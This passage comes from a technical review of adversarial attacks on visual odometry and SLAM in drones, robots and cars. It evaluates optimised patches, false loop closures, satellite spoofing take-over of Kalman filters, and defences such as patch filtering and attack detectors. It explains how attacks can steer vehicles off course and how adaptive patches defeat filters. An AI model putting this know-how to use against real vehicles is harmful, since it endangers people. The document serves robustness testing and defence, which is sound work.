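The share of frames lost hardly changes with noise strength. On fr1_360 it stays between 75.7 and 76.6 per cent from strength 0.05 to 0.30, and on fr1_room between 38.5 and 39.1 per cent from 0.10 upwards. At 0.10, the frames lost on fr1_room are the last 521 of the recording. The system probably lost track once in each run, at about the same difficult place, and never recovered its position. The 75.8 per cent figure therefore depends more on how early tracking failed than on how many frames the noise made unusable.

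Chance may also have a large effect on the results. When Gkeka and colleagues altered only the regions where a detector had found objects, fr1_desk2 lost 91.9 per cent of its frames at strength 0.005 but none at 0.05 or 0.10. They mention no repeated runs. Only fr1_desk kept every frame at all strengths, including 0.30. They attribute this to its small camera movements and many objects.

Gkeka and colleagues also ran the altered images through DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector and a SLAM back end. The attack at strength 0.10 raised the share of frames it lost from 9.3 to 98.5 per cent on fr1_360 and from 12.8 to 39.9 per cent on fr1_floor. Even without an attack, though, DXSLAM lost 65.8 per cent of the frames on fr1_desk, 51.7 per cent on fr1_room and 98 per cent on fr1_desk2, which they left out for that reason. On fr1_room, the attack at strength 0.05 reduced the loss to 15.8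 per cent, so only fr1_360 and fr1_floor are of much use for judging the attack.

Gkeka and colleagues did not test ORB-SLAM2 with its own ORB features on the altered images, nor did they test random noise of the same strength. Without the noise control, we can't tell whether the optimisation mattered. Several of their findings suggest that ordinary noise might have caused similar damage. Three different classifiers gave very similar results, and so did FGSM and PGD. The attack grew weaker when they used the same target label in every frame. They attribute the damage to features that jump from frame to frame, which any strong noise that changes with each frame could cause.

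Without the second control, the results don't show that the learned detector was the weak part. ORB features might well have failed sooner than GCNv2 on Gkeka and colleagues' images. In a different setting, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found in *Failure or Drift?* that plain Gaussian noise left ORB-SLAM2 with no usable trajectory at any strength they recorded.

Both controls are easy to run. A tester can randomly add or subtract $\epsilon$ at each pixel, with equal probability. Adding the perturbation computed for a different frame would be a stricter test, because it keeps the texture of the noise but is not tailored to the image. ORB-SLAM2 can then process the same files.

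Gkeka and colleagues also altered the depth images, and the system failed to estimate a single pose, even when the colour images were clean. The back end uses depth to place each point in space, so this failure came through the geometric part of the system.

### What ordinary corruption shows

Corruption benchmarks are useful for comparing learned and classical odometry because they are the only recent tests that run both on the same altered images. However, they leave an estimator's worst case unknown, because the rain, blur and sensor noise they use are not optimised against it.

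Thomas and colleagues compared ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM on 115 altered versions of one KITTI drive. Some effects, such as noise or brightness changes, altered the whole image in the same way. Others, such as fog, varied with scene depth, and a third group combined two effects. They first recorded whether a run returned a usable trajectory and only then computed the position error.

ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable trajectory in 62 of 101 attempts. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned one every time, but their errors often exceeded 100 metres. Not all of that error came from the corruption. DPVO's error was 125 to 129 metres under simulated rain, but Zhang and colleagues measured 109 metres on what appears to be the same drive, unaltered. A benchmark should report the clean error for the same route next to every corrupted one.

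Which of the two learned systems was more accurate depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with whole-image effects, and DROID-SLAM in all 33 with depth-aware effects. Thomas and colleagues then checked the combined effects against real driving recordings. DROID-SLAM still had the lower error in rain and in winter. In the evening, DPVO's error was lower by 10.9 metres, whereas in the simulated version DROID-SLAM's had been lower by 5.5 metres. If results in simulated darkness can favour the wrong system for real darkness, they are a poor guide to how the systems would compare under an optimised patch. The study used a single altered route and one run per condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

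Hefny and colleagues averaged three runs, but unequal sensors affect most of their comparisons. On an indoor recording with a simulated cracked lens, ORB-SLAM3's error rose by 1,564 per cent, from 0.010 to 0.171 metres, while DROID-SLAM's fell by 5 per cent, from 0.114 to 0.109 metres. The percentages make ORB-SLAM3 look far worse, but its error under the worst crack was only 6 centimetres larger than DROID-SLAM's. ORB-SLAM3 also had a depth camera, which DROID-SLAM lacked.

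Their feature-tracking test is a cleaner comparison because it changes only how the system finds and describes points. On a clean drive, ORB points lasted 8.2 frames on average and SuperPoint points lasted 7.9. The two were still close in simulated rain of 50 millimetres per hour. At 200 millimetres per hour, ORB matching failed completely, while SuperPoint points lasted 5.2 frames.

### The case for geometry

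The best evidence that outlier rejection helps comes from the version of ORB-SLAM3 to which Cioffi and Scaramuzza added learned flow. After each round of optimisation, its classical pipeline removes matches whose error is too large to come from ordinary noise, and repeats this four times. On real flights of a racing drone, the combined system with confidence weights had an average error of 0.63 metres, compared with 2.87 metres for DROID-SLAM and 1.38 metres for DPVO.

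Cioffi and Scaramuzza credit the redundancy of the classical pipeline, which registers each frame against a map and keeps working when many matches are wrong. But the comparison doesn't isolate outlier rejection, because the combined system also differs in its keyframes, mapping and loop closure. In addition, blur and fast movement caused the wrong matches, and no attacker had made them agree with one another.

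An attacker would aim for errors that agree with one another, as with the moving patch of Zhang and Mori and the projected video of Ebine and colleagues. Rules about how the vehicle can move exclude only some false motions. Geometry probably protects well against scattered errors but poorly against consistent ones, and the published attacks fit this pattern.

Thomas and colleagues describe another weakness, which outlier rejection can't fix. ORB-SLAM2 uses the same features to track, to recover after losing track and to recognise places it has already visited, so a disturbance that ruins the features also disables the recovery.

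### The case for learning

A network can use the area around a point and has learned from many scenes what a reliable match looks like. Cioffi and Scaramuzza's experiment also gives the best evidence in favor of learned matching. ORB-SLAM3 completed two of seven hard simulated recordings with its own matching, and all seven with learned flow. They explain that sudden movements carry points outside the area where ORB-SLAM3 searches for them, whereas the learned flow did not need the motion to be predicted.

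The flow network was trained on the same simulated data set, which gives it an advantage on that data. On the real drone flights, learned flow alone completed only one more recording than ORB matching, so most of the gain came from the confidence weights.

Accuracy on clean data gives only limited support for choosing learned odometry over classical odometry. Across eleven unaltered KITTI drives, Thomas and colleagues found a median error of 8.2 metres for ORB-SLAM2, 64.9 for DPVO and 82.0 for DROID-SLAM, though ORB-SLAM2 was off by 518 metres on one drive. On the three indoor drone flights with a forward-facing camera, ORB-SLAM3 with its own matching beat both DPVO and DROID-SLAM. Loop closure may explain part of the classical systems' advantage, at least over DPVO, which has none. Learned systems have the clearest advantage where classical ones lose track.

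Whether it is an advantage to keep producing estimates depends on the vehicle. After two missing frames in a drone recording, the ORB-based systems reported that they had lost tracking, while the learned ones continued by assuming steady motion. For a drone that can neither hover nor switch to another sensor, a rough estimate may be more useful than a warning. Classical systems also don't always give a warning. In simulated night fog, ORB-SLAM3's error jumped from 0.3 to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 to 21 metres, but it still returned a trajectory.

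### The ranking and the missing experiment

There is not enough evidence to rank learned and classical odometry under attack. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have optimised a patch against each kind of system and tested every patch on both. In tests of ordinary corruption so far, systems with classical matching lost track more often, while DPVO and DROID-SLAM kept producing poses that could be far off. The division between learned and classical may also be too coarse, since combining learned matching with a classical pipeline gave the best results on the drone flights.

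Cioffi and Scaramuzza's published code for ORB-SLAM3 with learned flow, with and without confidence weights, is a good starting point for the missing experiment. A tester could compare these two versions with the original ORB-SLAM3, with DROID-VO, which uses the same flow network, and with TartanVO. The tester would optimise a patch against each system on some routes, then test all five systems on other routes with every patch, a random texture and the bare wall. Loop closure would be off, and every system would get its scale from the same source.

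The differences between neighbouring systems would then be interpretable. If the worst-case damage rises when learned flow replaces ORB matching, the learned matching is easier to attack. If the damage falls again when the confidence weights are added, the weights help even against a pattern designed to defeat them. Lower damage in the combined system than in DROID-VO would be the first direct evidence that a classical pipeline protects a learned front end from attack.

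The test runs would take little computing time. Testing five patches, a random texture and a bare wall on ten routes of 600 frames, with five runs each, requires 210,000 frames per system. Cioffi and Scaramuzza measured 0.16 seconds per frame for DROID-VO on a drone recording, and at that speed the runs would take a little over nine hours. Most of the effort would go into attacking the original ORB-SLAM3, because a half-hearted search for an attack would decide the ranking in its favour.

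## Testing the whole navigation system

The tests so far end with an estimated trajectory. On a vehicle, a controller compares that estimate with the planned path and steers to reduce the difference. Before the controller uses the estimate, loop closure may revise it and data from other sensors may outweigh it, so the same odometry error can cause a crash or have no effect.

### When a wrong estimate becomes a wrong movement

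Let $p$ be the true position, $\hat p$ the estimated one and $e = \hat p - p$ the error. A controller that works well keeps the estimate on the planned position $p^*$, so

$$p = p^* - e$$

When the controller corrects for a false position estimate, the vehicle leaves its path by the full error in the opposite direction, while its own log shows it on course. If the estimate drifts to the right at 10 centimetres per second, the vehicle moves to the left at that speed. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in self-driving cars, whose controllers constantly steer back to the centre of the lane.

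The error a vehicle can tolerate depends on the space around it. Shen and colleagues calculate that a car on a local road leaves the pavement after deviating sideways by about 0.9 metres and enters the opposite lane after 2.4 metres. If the camera alone determined the position, the yaw bias from the earlier example, 0.05 degrees per frame with frames 1 metre apart, would exceed the 0.9-metre limit after about 45 metres. Obstacle detection would not necessarily help, because the driving systems they describe can detect that the car has left the road only through localisation.

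An attack can also disrupt a robot's movement without giving it a false position. In *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Deng and colleagues explain that a robot with too few matches tries to recover its position, and slows down or turns around to collect more features.

In a closed loop, each wrong movement changes the next image. A drone may lose sight of a patch if it turns away, or see it larger if it turns towards it. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their attack, because they made their patches from pictures taken on the normal route. They argue that a vehicle far enough off course to weaken the patch has already been diverted. That may be true in a narrow street, but in an open area the vehicle could recover.

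### Ten simulated flights towards a building

Nemcovsky and colleagues used TartanVO to steer a simulated drone in the city scene from their earlier tests. They ran ten flights, each from a different starting point to a random target near the board. At every step, a simple path follower computed the next movement from the estimated position, and the renderer drew the next image from the drone's actual position. Each flight covered 45 metres in 270 frames, and TartanVO still received the true length of every step.

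The most harmful of four universal patches raised the average position error to 71 per cent of the distance, or about 32 metres. This was only 1.12 times the clean run's error, which must have been about 28.5 metres. The patch added roughly 3.4 metres of error, about as much as it had added after 10 metres on unseen recorded routes.

The clean run was poor for at least two likely reasons. Heading errors accumulate, and random ones alone would raise the clean error from 26 per cent of the distance after 10 metres to about 55 per cent after 45 metres. The textureless black board in the clean run probably also increased the error, because it fills the whole image for the last 13 metres of a straight flight to its centre.

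The result shows that patches optimised on 10-metre recordings can still have some effect on longer flights in which the estimate controls the drone. But this drone was already lost without a patch, so the result does not show that a patch can push a drone off a course it would otherwise have held. The 32 metres are the gap between the estimated and true positions, and Nemcovsky and colleagues give no figures for missed targets or collisions.

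The 12 per cent difference could also be partly chance, because it comes from only ten flights and is for the best of four patches. The comparison includes neither a random pattern nor a bare wall. A more informative test would start with an estimator that reaches the target on clean runs, then repeat the same flights with each texture and record the distance and direction of every miss.

The warehouse simulation of Ebine and colleagues, in which a moving picture made a drone descend, comes closer to this. Without the attack, ORB-SLAM3's estimate followed the planned path well, although the true path was several metres off. Under attack, the drone moved in the opposite direction to the error, as the equation predicts. Ebine and colleagues report a deviation of about 70 metres in their results and about 60 in their conclusion. It is so large partly because the simplified drone always flew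 forwards and the controller could correct only its height and sideways position. The simulation is better evidence than the TartanVO flights that an attacker can choose the direction of the error, but it used a large moving picture, not a printed patch.

### A real robot in a corridor

Chen and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with a real robot and a real patch. A small robot used ORB-SLAM3 to steer along a corridor to a destination 8.5 metres away, and the patch, about 30 centimetres square, was on a rubbish bin. The robot steered straight ahead without the patch but towards the wall with it.

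They describe the outcome as a collision, but they infer this from the estimated trajectory, which crosses the wall on the map. When the estimate is wrong, that crossing does not show where the robot actually was. The robot still turned towards the wall because of a wrong estimate, an effect that tests on recorded data cannot demonstrate.

The evidence is still thin, because Chen and colleagues mention no repeated runs of this test and no runs with an ordinary poster on the bin. In their separate corridor measurements, ORB-SLAM3 had an average error of 1.52 metres without an attack, while a robot in the middle of a 2-metre corridor has less than a metre on either side. The robot could have driven straight only if most of the error lay along the corridor or if this run was unusually accurate. Ten runs each with the patch, an ordinary poster and the bare bin would show how often the robot turns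 towards the wall with and without the patch.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real robot that ran ORB-SLAM3 and drove itself through places on their campus where they had added objects, stickers or projected light. They repeated each experiment 20 times. Their main results are success rates and numbers of map points, which do not measure how far the robot strayed from its route. To test higher speeds, they removed frames from a recorded video, so ORB-SLAM3's estimate could not affect the driving in those tests.

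### How loop closure removes error or adds it

ORB-SLAM3 corrects its estimate at three rates. As Xu and colleagues explain, it adjusts only the newest pose after each frame. When it adds a keyframe, a frame it keeps for the map, it adjusts the nearby poses and map points together. When it recognises an earlier place, it adjusts the whole map. A vehicle that stands still adds few keyframes, so errors can build up without the keyframe correction. A test route should therefore include a stop in view of the patch.

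A simple case in one dimension shows how loop closure works. Suppose the odometry has added up $n$ steps, each with a standard error of $\sigma_o$, and the system then recognises its starting point with a standard error of $\sigma_c$. If $r$ is the gap between the two resulting positions, least squares moves the latest position by

$$\Delta = \frac{n\,\sigma_o^2}{n\,\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_c^2}\; r$$

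and spreads the shift evenly over the steps. With 100 steps and both standard errors at 10 centimetres, the correction removes 99 per cent of the gap. If the vehicle has really returned and its estimate is 1.5 metres off, the latest position moves by 1.49 metres and the one halfway along by 0.74.

The formula applies the same correction whether or not the recognition is correct. If the system mistakes its surroundings for a place 20 metres away, the correction moves the latest position by 19.8 metres and distorts earlier positions that were right. Some systems limit the influence of a match that conflicts with the other data. The controller also receives this error all at once, whereas a patch that biases the odometry shifts the estimate gradually. A tester should measure how the vehicle reacts to both sudden jumps and slow drift.

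Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues (2022) attacked this step in *Perceptual Aliasing++*. According to Nemcovsky and colleagues, a simple patch with strong texture, placed at particular points in a scene, caused false loop closures and degraded leading SLAM systems. Xu and colleagues report that the patch passed all the geometric checks in ORB-SLAM indoors. This is plausible because two copies of a flat pattern have many matching points, all explained by a single camera motion, so a check that would reject a chance resemblance accepts the copy.

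*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, reports a similar experiment with ORB-SLAM2, in which a T-junction was made to look like a stretch of straight road elsewhere on the map. When the vehicle reached the junction, the system reported a loop closure and moved its estimated position to the other road. A vehicle following a planned route would then misjudge where to turn.

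Such errors also happen without an attacker. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) call different places that look alike one of the main causes of SLAM failure. They point out that such places create many false measurements that agree with one another. A large group of false matches can defeat RANSAC for the same reason. In *Bag-of-Word-Groups (BoWG)*, Fei, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that repetitive texture in narrow pipes confuses conventional loop closure.

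Newer learned models do not remove the problem. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes an indoor recording in which changed window blinds contributed to false place matches. For some frames, all nine retrieved reference images came from the wrong location, and such matches can lead to plausible poses in the wrong part of the map. This episode was chosen because retrieval failed there, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that place recognition on its own has little defence against a well-designed attack.

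Attacks are also easier where places already look alike. Xu and colleagues searched recorded routes for pairs of places that looked similar but not enough to trigger a loop closure, so that a small change could trigger one. They had difficulty finding such pairs in two data sets that they describe as recorded in a single hall. A tester can run the same search on the vehicle's own routes and focus the tests on the most similar pairs. The tester can then compare each reported closure with the true position to count false closures, which can't be identified from trajectory error alone.

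### What a gyroscope can absorb

Most vehicles don't rely on a camera alone. A gyroscope measures rotation directly, and a patch has no effect on it. Suppose the camera and the gyroscope both measure the yaw of each step, with independent errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_g$. The most accurate average weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, which gives vision the weight

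$$w_v = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_g^2} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

If the noise is 0.10 degrees for vision and 0.05 degrees for the gyroscope, vision has a weight of 0.2. A patch that biases the visual yaw by 0.05 degrees per frame therefore biases the combined yaw by 0.01 degrees per frame. On the straight 200-metre road from the earlier example, the sideways error falls from 17.5 to 3.5 metres, which is still enough to take a car off the road.

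The next table shows how the same visual bias of 0.05 degrees passes through with other noise values.

| Vision noise | Gyroscope noise | Weight of vision | Remaining bias per frame | Sideways error after 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 0.05° | 0.2 | 0.010° | 3.5 m |
| 0.05° | 0.05° | 0.5 | 0.025° | 8.7 m |
| 0.025° | 0.05° | 0.8 | 0.040° | 14.0 m |
| 0.10° | 0.20° | 0.8 | 0.040° | 14.0 m |

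The system gives vision more weight when vision's reported noise falls or the gyroscope's rises, for instance because of vibration. These weights depend on the noise that the system assumes or estimates, not on the actual error. A patch that produces sharp, consistent matches could therefore bias the yaw estimate from vision while lowering its estimated noise, which would increase the weight given to the wrong estimate.

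The example also assumes that the gyroscope has no bias. Real gyroscopes have a slowly changing bias, which visual-inertial systems, which combine a camera with inertial sensors, typically estimate by comparing the gyroscope with the camera. If the visual yaw is too high by 0.05 degrees in every frame, the software may attribute the steady difference to the gyroscope and correct the wrong sensor. The corrected gyroscope reading then matches the false visual turn, and the weighting no longer protects the estimate. At 30 frames per second, the software would have to accept a gyroscope bias of 1.5 degrees per second, so a tight limit on the estimated bias would help.

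Inertial sensors protect position estimates less than rotation estimates. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Without satellite positioning or another external reference, the system must rely on vision to correct this error, so a false visual estimate of translation can greatly affect the position estimate even if the gyroscope keeps the heading nearly right.

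### When one source takes over

Fusion can fail more completely than these weights suggest. Shen and colleagues studied false satellite signals, not cameras. They attacked the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, which combines satellite positioning, inertial sensors and LiDAR, a laser scanner whose measurements it compares with a stored map. The software uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position and then corrects it with each measurement. In one dimension, the share of the correction and the test for outliers are

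$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R}$$

where $x$ is the predicted position, $P$ its variance, $z$ the measurement and $R$ the variance of the measurement. $K$ is the inverse-variance weight from the gyroscope example. If $\chi^2$ exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter treats the measurement as an outlier and discards it or uses only part of it.

Shen and colleagues searched for the false positions that would cause the largest deviation within ten seconds. On noise-free synthetic data, these never moved the estimated position by more than 8 centimetres, because the LiDAR corrected it five times between consecutive satellite measurements. On data from a real drive, fusion kept the deviation from even the best attack below the 0.9 metres needed to leave the road in 76 per cent of the time windows.

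In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the deviation passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. In most of these windows, the uncertainty of both the filter and the LiDAR was high, so the filter gave the satellite signal more weight. Once the false signal had moved the estimate far enough, the correct LiDAR positions failed the outlier test. If the standard deviation $\sqrt{P+R}$ is 10 centimetres, for example, this happens when the estimate is about 20 centimetres off. The filter then rejects the LiDAR positions that could have corrected the estimate, which Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect.

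The full attack waits for such a period, then increases the false offset. With the best settings for each of six recordings, at least 97 per cent of attacks lasting up to two minutes produced enough deviation to take the car off the road. With settings chosen beforehand, the success rate was 84 per cent. Including the controller's reaction changed the results by less than 4 per cent, which suggests that steering does not prevent the attack from working.

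An attacker would find it harder to do the same with a printed patch. The satellite attacker follows the car and chooses a new false position every second, while a patch is fixed and affects the estimate only while it is in view. Odometry also supplies movements, not absolute positions. Still, any filter that weights its sources by their reported uncertainty can be taken over for the same reason. The risk is greatest where the camera reports high confidence and the other sources are weak, for example between tall buildings. Tests should include such places, not only those with good satellite reception.

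### Visual-inertial systems and incidents outside research

As of October 2026, no published attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to target visual-inertial odometry directly. The closest work concerns drones and robots that navigate by camera without satellite positioning. Ebine and colleagues attacked ORB-SLAM3 running on camera input alone. They suggest inertial sensors as a defence but did not test them. They also caution that commercial drones may filter or combine sensor data in ways that weaken the attack. ORB-SLAM3 has a visual-inertial mode, so repeating their simulation with and without inertial data would be a good first test.

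*Not Losing Your Way* reports that even without an attacker, visual-inertial drones can still drift in places with little or repetitive texture. In its 900 simulated runs, slower flight and added visible marks were associated with fewer diverging estimates. Places where ordinary visual-inertial odometry struggles are sensible for the first attack tests, because a patch there competes with few other features.

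Attacks on satellite positioning have occurred outside the laboratory for years. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. Nemcovsky and colleagues, Ebine and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues describe the threat to visual odometry but cite no incidents outside research. Such attacks may still have occurred without being recognized, because an operator whose drone drifts into a wall has little reason to suspect that a poster caused the crash and may record it as an ordinary navigation fault.

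### From simulation to a moving vehicle

Closed-loop simulation is the natural first step because a crash does no damage and the true position is known exactly. Next, a real vehicle can drive or fly using an external positioning system while the estimator runs under attack without steering it. In the corridor flights in *Not Losing Your Way*, motion capture controlled the drone, and the visual-inertial estimate was used only to determine when to add marks. This setup exposes the estimator to real blur and vibration at little risk, but leaves out the effect of the estimate on the vehicle's movement. The estimate should steer the vehicle only after these tests, on a closed site and with an operator who can take over, as Chen and colleagues arranged for their robot.

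In every run, the tester should record the raw odometry, the position after loop closure, the fused position, the control command and the true position, all timestamped by the same clock. If the raw odometry is off by 3 metres but the fused position by only 0.3 metres, the other sensors have corrected most of the error caused by the attack. If the fused position is accurate but the vehicle still leaves its path, the fault is in the controller. The tester can confirm the cause by repeating the run in simulation and substituting the true value at one point, for example by blocking a single false loop closure.

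The tester should report in how many runs the vehicle left the permitted path, how close it came to an obstacle, and how often it stopped safely. A stop may be acceptable for a warehouse robot but not for a drone over a crowd, so the tester needs to decide before the first run whether a stop counts as a failure.

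## Adding protections and testing them again

A tester can protect the image, the matches or the estimated motion, or add a comparison between sensors. Most published protections were developed for other tasks. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) cover image classification and object detection in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, and warn that no single mechanism handles every threat. Odometry needs finer image detail than classification does, so a filter that leaves a picture recognisable may still ruin the motion estimate.

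### Removing the patch from the image

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) are designed to erase an adversarial patch before the flow network receives the image. Both divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and mark the blocks with the strongest changes in brightness or colour. LGS darkens the marked areas, while ILP fills them with colours from their edges. Both methods rely on the patch having more contrast than the scene around it.

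*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested both on KITTI images with seven flow networks. The table gives the results for three of the networks, in pixels. "Change" is the average difference in flow outside the patch between the same image with and without the patch.

| Network and protection | Clean flow error | Change from an ordinary patch | Change from a patch made for this protection |
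|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, none | 15.42 | 73.74 | – |
| FlowNetC, LGS | 16.70 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| FlowNetC, ILP | 16.46 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| PWC-Net, none | 13.26 | 2.17 | – |
| PWC-Net, LGS | 14.61 | 3.34 | 4.13 |
| PWC-Net, ILP | 14.52 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT, none | 0.63 | 0.33 | – |
| RAFT, LGS | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| RAFT, ILP | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The filters make a good network much less accurate on clean images. RAFT's error more than doubles, because the filters also erase useful texture. The same would probably happen to ORB-SLAM3, which finds its corners in high-contrast areas.

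The last column shows why a protection needs a new attack. With an ordinary patch, ILP seems to remove 94 per cent of the damage to FlowNetC. Scheurer and colleagues then optimised patches with the filter in place. The filter's thresholds give no useful gradient, so they passed the gradient through those steps unchanged. For LGS, they also added a penalty on contrast inside the patch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\|$$

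The first term is lowest when the flow points the opposite way. The attack on ILP used a similar penalty, and the new patch restored three-quarters of the original damage.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that the filters make the other networks less robust. This overstates the case, because their measure counts any change in the flow as damage, even an improvement. A high-contrast patch can draw the filter away from the rest of the picture, improving the flow there, as they saw with RAFT. Even so, an unoptimised chessboard changed RAFT's flow by 1.45 pixels with LGS and by only 0.19 without it, so the filter gives an attacker a new way to influence the estimate. Scheurer and colleagues did not measure the effect on camera pose.

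### Flagging unusual texture and reweighting the matches

Chen and colleagues, who hid repeated dots in roadside posters, also built a defence and added it to the five SLAM systems they had attacked. The defence assumes that these posters have denser texture than the objects around them.

The first step converts each frame into a texture image with the Weber Local Descriptor, which compares a pixel $x_c$ with its neighbours $x_i$ in proportion to its own brightness:

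$$\xi(x_c) = \arctan\left(\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_c}{x_c}\right)$$

If a pixel has a brightness of 50 and its eight neighbours have 60, the sum is 1.6 and $\xi$ is 58 degrees. If the light doubles, the values become 100 and 120, and $\xi$ stays the same. A second value records the direction in which brightness changes. To save time, the software concentrates on likely places such as roadsides and buildings.

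In the second step, a variational autoencoder compresses the texture image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. Such a network rebuilds familiar textures well, so a large difference between its input and output indicates an unusual texture. Chen and colleagues do not say how large the difference must be to raise an alarm.

After an alarm, the back end changes how it fits poses to matches over several frames. It minimises

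$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{r_j}{\mu}\right)^2 \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\mu}{r_j}\right)^2 E_{ij}\right)$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the measured and predicted position of point $j$ in frame $i$, $r_j$ is the point's reliability and $\mu$ is a constant. Differentiating with respect to $E_{ij}$ gives the weight of each match:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + (\mu/r_j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

With $\mu = 1$, a match that is 3 pixels off has a weight of 0.5 if its reliability is 3, and 0.03 if its reliability is 0.5. A match that is only 0.1 pixels off keeps a weight above 0.95 in both cases. The formula suppresses unreliable matches only when they disagree with the current pose. It should help against the scattered false matches that a dotted poster causes, but less against a moving picture whose matches all fit one false motion.

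The paper contradicts itself about the reliability $r_j$. It states that $r_j$ rises with the density of surrounding features, but also that the method favours points from sparse regions. If $r_j$ rose with density, points on the poster would keep more weight than the others, so anyone rebuilding the defence should make $r_j$ fall with density.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector in 100 real driving scenarios, some with ordinary billboards and pedestrians. It flagged 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 62 scenarios without an attack. With so few scenarios, the true detection rate could be as low as 82 per cent and the false-alarm rate as high as 5 per cent.

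The next table shows position errors in metres on three public recordings without the attack, with the attack, and with both the attack and the defence.

| System | KITTI 07 | Complex Urban 28 | 4Seasons, parking garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM2 | 3.31 → 20.39 → 3.36 | 10.73 → 34.94 → 12.61 | 3.78 → lost → 3.70 |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 3.37 → 14.50 → 4.15 | 9.30 → 31.05 → 12.89 | 1.60 → 8.37 → 2.02 |
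| DynaSLAM | 3.25 → 23.20 → 3.07 | 9.28 → 28.35 → 8.20 | 1.58 → 9.20 → 1.60 |
| pl-SVO | 17.62 → 23.21 → 19.15 | 16.47 → 29.30 → 15.26 | 14.75 → lost → 10.02 |
| SVO Pro | 14.77 → 21.82 → 15.26 | 15.90 → 25.15 → 17.32 | 10.03 → lost → 8.07 |

The defence removes most of the added error, and every system that had lost track completed its run. In 10 of the 25 combinations of system and recording, the error with both attack and defence was lower than in the clean run. Either the new weights improve accuracy in general or the results vary a lot between runs. Running the defence on clean recordings with the new weights switched on would help to separate these explanations. It would also show how a false alarm affects accuracy, which Chen and colleagues do not report. They argue that the defence has no effect on clean runs because the weights change only after an alarm.

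The defence was less effective indoors. In the corridor, DynaSLAM's error was 1.98 metres without the attack, 5.77 with it and 3.95 when the defence was added. The defence reduced SVO Pro's error only from 9.16 to 8.60 metres, compared with 5.39 without the attack.

The matching stage may already have other protections, such as RANSAC or learned confidence weights. These also depend on false matches being in the minority or looking unreliable.

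### Checking the estimated pose

The simplest check on the estimated motion is whether the vehicle could physically have made it. A car that can turn at most 30 degrees per second can turn at most one degree between frames at 30 frames per second. This rule catches a jump of 10 degrees but misses a steady bias of 0.05 degrees per frame. It doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the vehicle stays within the limit, but a skid or a gust of wind could trigger it.

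A second network can instead look for signs of an attack inside the pose estimator. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, did this for a spacecraft approaching a satellite. Here "relative pose" means the satellite's position and orientation relative to the camera, estimated from one image, rather than the motion between two frames.

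For each image, they computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the estimator's nine outputs. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, used these nine sets of values to classify the image as normal or attacked. They trained it on 15,000 normal samples and 15,000 altered with FGSM, the one-step attack.

They report an average detection accuracy of 99.21 per cent in simulation and 96.29 per cent on images of a scale model in a laboratory. The individual results they list average slightly higher, at 99.5 and 97.8 per cent. On the laboratory images, accuracy was lowest (90.44 per cent) for the weakest attack, which had a strength of 0.01. That may matter little here, because an attack of this strength never made the spacecraft miss its target in their simulated approaches.

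The method could work on a pose network such as SC-Depth, which has six outputs and internal features that a detector can analyse, but the accuracy figures don't carry over. The laboratory images showed one known object on a black background, whereas a car constantly passes new scenery. The detector was also trained and tested on the same type of attack at the same strengths, and never on a patch. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, and for a vehicle that is rarely attacked, it is mainly the false alarms that matter. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of one per cent means 18 false alarms per minute. Wang, Aouf and colleagues leave correcting the pose after an alarm to future work.

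Malone and colleagues asked how accurate an attack detector would have to be to help a robot that navigates by place recognition. They simulated the detector with software that raised alarms at random, at set rates of hits and false alarms, and they applied the attacks to image features instead of the images. The robot could travel at two speeds. In each zone of the route, one speed carried a 10 per cent chance of attack per image and the other 70 per cent. After ten alarms, the robot tried each speed for ten images and kept the one that caused fewer alarms.

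A detector with 75 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms roughly halved the average position error. The error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres for one recognition method in an office, and from 1.44 to 0.57 metres for another on a campus. The largest errors, of about 35 and 82 metres, did not change. A detector with 50 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms brought no consistent improvement.

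A mediocre detector is enough here because the robot counts alarms over several images. At the dangerous speed, the expected share of images with an alarm is $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.60$. At the safe speed, it is $0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.30$. Over ten images, that is about six alarms at the dangerous speed and three at the safe speed.

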